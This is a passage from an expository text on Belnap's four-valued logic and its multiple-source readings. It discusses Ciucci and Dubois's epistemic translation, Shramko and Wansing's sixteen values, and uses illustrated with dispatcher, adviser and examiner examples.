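In the second row, the police have said that the bridge is open, the hospital has said that its generator works, and nobody disagrees. Any dispatcher would send the patient, but the computer returns "unknown" for the two statements together. Belnap's table gives T, which is surely more useful. The source processor of Avron, Ben-Naim and Konikowska also gets this case right, because it doesn't track who said what. It counts "p and q" as told true once at least one source has affirmed p and at least one has affirmed q. For the same reason, it can count "p and not p" as told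 true, which never happens with capacities.

Another drawback of the third row is that no statement gets the value B, even though the three reports cannot all be correct. The reports meet Ciucci and Dubois's criterion for coherent sources, which is that every two reports have some situation in common. Belnap's computer, working with several set-ups, would give "p and q" the value B.

Ciucci and Dubois recognise that their logic is more cautious than classical logic even when the information is consistent. They describe one remedy, an extra rule that joins two reports whenever they are compatible. With this rule, the second row gives T. In the third row, the rule produces three combined reports, "p and q", "p and not q" and "q and not p", so p, q and "p and q" all become B. These values make the conflict visible but no longer show that nobody directly contradicted the police or the hospital.

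Two special cases show that ignorance makes the table for "or" unreliable and conflict makes the table for "and" unreliable. If there is only one source, it accepts "p and q" exactly when it accepts both parts, but it may accept "p or q" without accepting either. In *From paraconsistent three-valued logics to multiple-source epistemic logic* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2013), there are two sources and each has an answer to every question. Some source then accepts "p or q" exactly when some source accepts p or some source accepts q, but one source may accept p and the other q without either accepting "p and q". Both tables are reliable only when all the information amounts to one complete report, which leaves just the classical values true and false.

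### Belnap's logic inside a larger one

Dubois argued in *Reasoning about ignorance and contradiction* (2012) that a simple logic of information can reproduce many-valued logics while the sources' statements stay classical. The 2019 paper proves that such a translation preserves every valid inference of Belnap's logic.

The translation writes □A for "at least one source's report entails A". The four values of an atomic sentence p become:

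| Value of p | Translation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T | □p ∧ ¬□¬p | some source accepts p and none rejects it |
| F | □¬p ∧ ¬□p | some source rejects p and none accepts it |
| B | □p ∧ □¬p | some source accepts p and some source rejects it |
| N | ¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p | no source accepts or rejects p |

Sentences with □ are either true or false, so they obey classical logic. To translate the claim that a compound sentence is designated (T or B), one uses the De Morgan laws to move each "not" directly in front of an atomic sentence, then puts □ in front of every unnegated atomic sentence and every negated one.

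The sentence "p or not p" becomes □p ∨ □¬p, "some source accepts p or some source rejects p". This is false if nobody has reported on p, which is why Belnap's logic has no law of excluded middle. Every source does accept "p or not p" as a whole, and □(p ∨ ¬p) is a law of the larger logic. Similarly, "p and q" becomes □p ∧ □q, which can be true if one source accepts p and another accepts q, whereas □(p ∧ q) requires a single source to accept both. Dubois's two cases come from reading Belnap's compounds as if the □ stood in front of the whole sentence.

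Disjunctive syllogism also fails. Its premises become □p ∨ □q and □¬p. Since one source may accept p while another rejects it, □¬p does not rule out □p, so □q does not follow.

The translation puts □ only in front of a letter or a negated letter, and never puts "not" in front of □. Within these limits, □p and □¬p behave like two unrelated letters of classical logic. They are Belnap's two marks, and his logic amounts to classical reasoning about those marks using only "and" and "or". None of the special laws for □ can be stated within these limits.

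Set-ups distinguish far fewer cases than Boolean capacities do, since two atomic sentences have 4 × 4 = 16 set-ups but 166 capacities. Two imaginary sources can produce any set-up, with one affirming everything told true and the other denying everything told false. A set-up therefore cannot preserve how real sources combined their claims.

Richer four-valued languages recover only some of this. With the second negation of BS4 or the extra operations of DDT, one can say that nobody has affirmed p. But the marks of a compound still depend only on the marks of its parts, so these languages cannot express that a single source has affirmed both p and q.

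The larger logic can also express other ways of handling conflict. In it, Pietz and Rivieccio's rule of accepting only T requires that some source accepts an atomic sentence and none rejects it. In an older method for inconsistent databases, a conclusion follows if some consistent part of the data entails it and no consistent part entails its negation. This condition also corresponds to T if each consistent part is treated as a source.

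### Sources that send four values

Ciucci and Dubois require each source to be consistent. But a source that is itself a Belnap computer may report B, and this case led Shramko and Wansing to sixteen values. Their *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several such computers that send their results to a server.

Suppose one computer sends the server T for "the bridge is open" and another sends B. Combining the values into B would lose the information that the first computer found no dispute, so the server records the set {T, B}. The two logicians consider even the full set {N, F, T, B} an adequate record of what four computers sent, though they mention that Meyer had written of "madness" in 1978.

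Several of the new values would help a dispatcher decide whom to call:

| Received by the server | Situation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| {T, F} | two computers give clear but opposite answers | ask their operators to compare evidence |
| {B} | every computer that replied has conflicting reports | ask each operator to sort out its own reports |
| {N} | the computers that replied have no information | send a car to look |
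| nothing | no computer has replied | check the connection |

With only four values, the first two rows would both be B and the last two would both be N. The sets still do not record how many computers sent each value. For example, if three city departments send T, B and B, the result is {T, B}, the same as for T, T and B.

The sixteen values have three orders, rather than the two in Belnap's logic. In Belnap's truth order, a value rises by gaining truth or losing falsity. Shramko and Wansing split this into a truth order and a falsity order, and keep the information order, which is set inclusion. Each of the two logical orders has its own "and", "or" and "not". With either set of connectives, the valid inferences are the same as Belnap's, so the extra values improve the records without allowing new conclusions.

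Wansing has since applied the construction to other basic values. He adds "meaningful" and "nonsensical" to true and false, which again gives sixteen combinations of what somebody may have told the computer. He also sketches an extension to 65,536 values with five orders.

Using sixteen values does not resolve Dubois's objection, because the server still calculates the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. Keeping whole reports is not a substitute for the sixteen values, since no situation fits a report that contradicts itself. If the computers forwarded their informants' original statements, the server could use Ciucci and Dubois's method and would not need the extra values.

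### What this means for preferences

The objection matters less for models of preference than for a question-answering computer. An analyst usually tests S(x,y) directly for support and opposition instead of deriving its value from simpler sentences, so the value does not depend on the tables for "and" and "or", which can go wrong. N and B can then be labels for the results of the two tests and need not be truth values.

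The trouble starts when someone combines S(x,y) with S(y,x) to find out how x and y are related. Suppose two advisers compare repairing the bridge (x) with replacing it (y):

| Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | S(x,y), S(y,x) | What both advisers reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| repair is strictly better | replacement is strictly better | (B,B) | indifference and incomparability |
| the plans are equally good | the plans are incomparable | (B,B) | strict preference either way |

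This has the same structure as the earlier example of the police and the engineers, with S(x,y) for p and S(y,x) for q. Indifference is S(x,y) ∧ S(y,x), which has the value B in both rows under the tables, although neither adviser in the first row believes it. The advisers in the first row need to argue about which plan is better, while those in the second need to argue about whether cost can be compared with length of service at all. Both rows have the pair (B,B), so the pair doesn't show which discussion is needed.

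The five examiners split two against two over candidates b and e, which gave (F,F), so the tables make "b and e are incomparable" exactly true. "Incomparable" may be a fair name for the committee's collective position, since neither candidate has a majority, but four of the five examiners think that one of the candidates is better.

Under Ciucci and Dubois's method, the committee would keep each person's complete judgment about a pair and check compound statements against those judgments. With five examiners and ten pairs, it would store at most fifty judgments, which it has already collected. The chair can still use the four values to find the pairs that need attention, then look up who disagrees about what.
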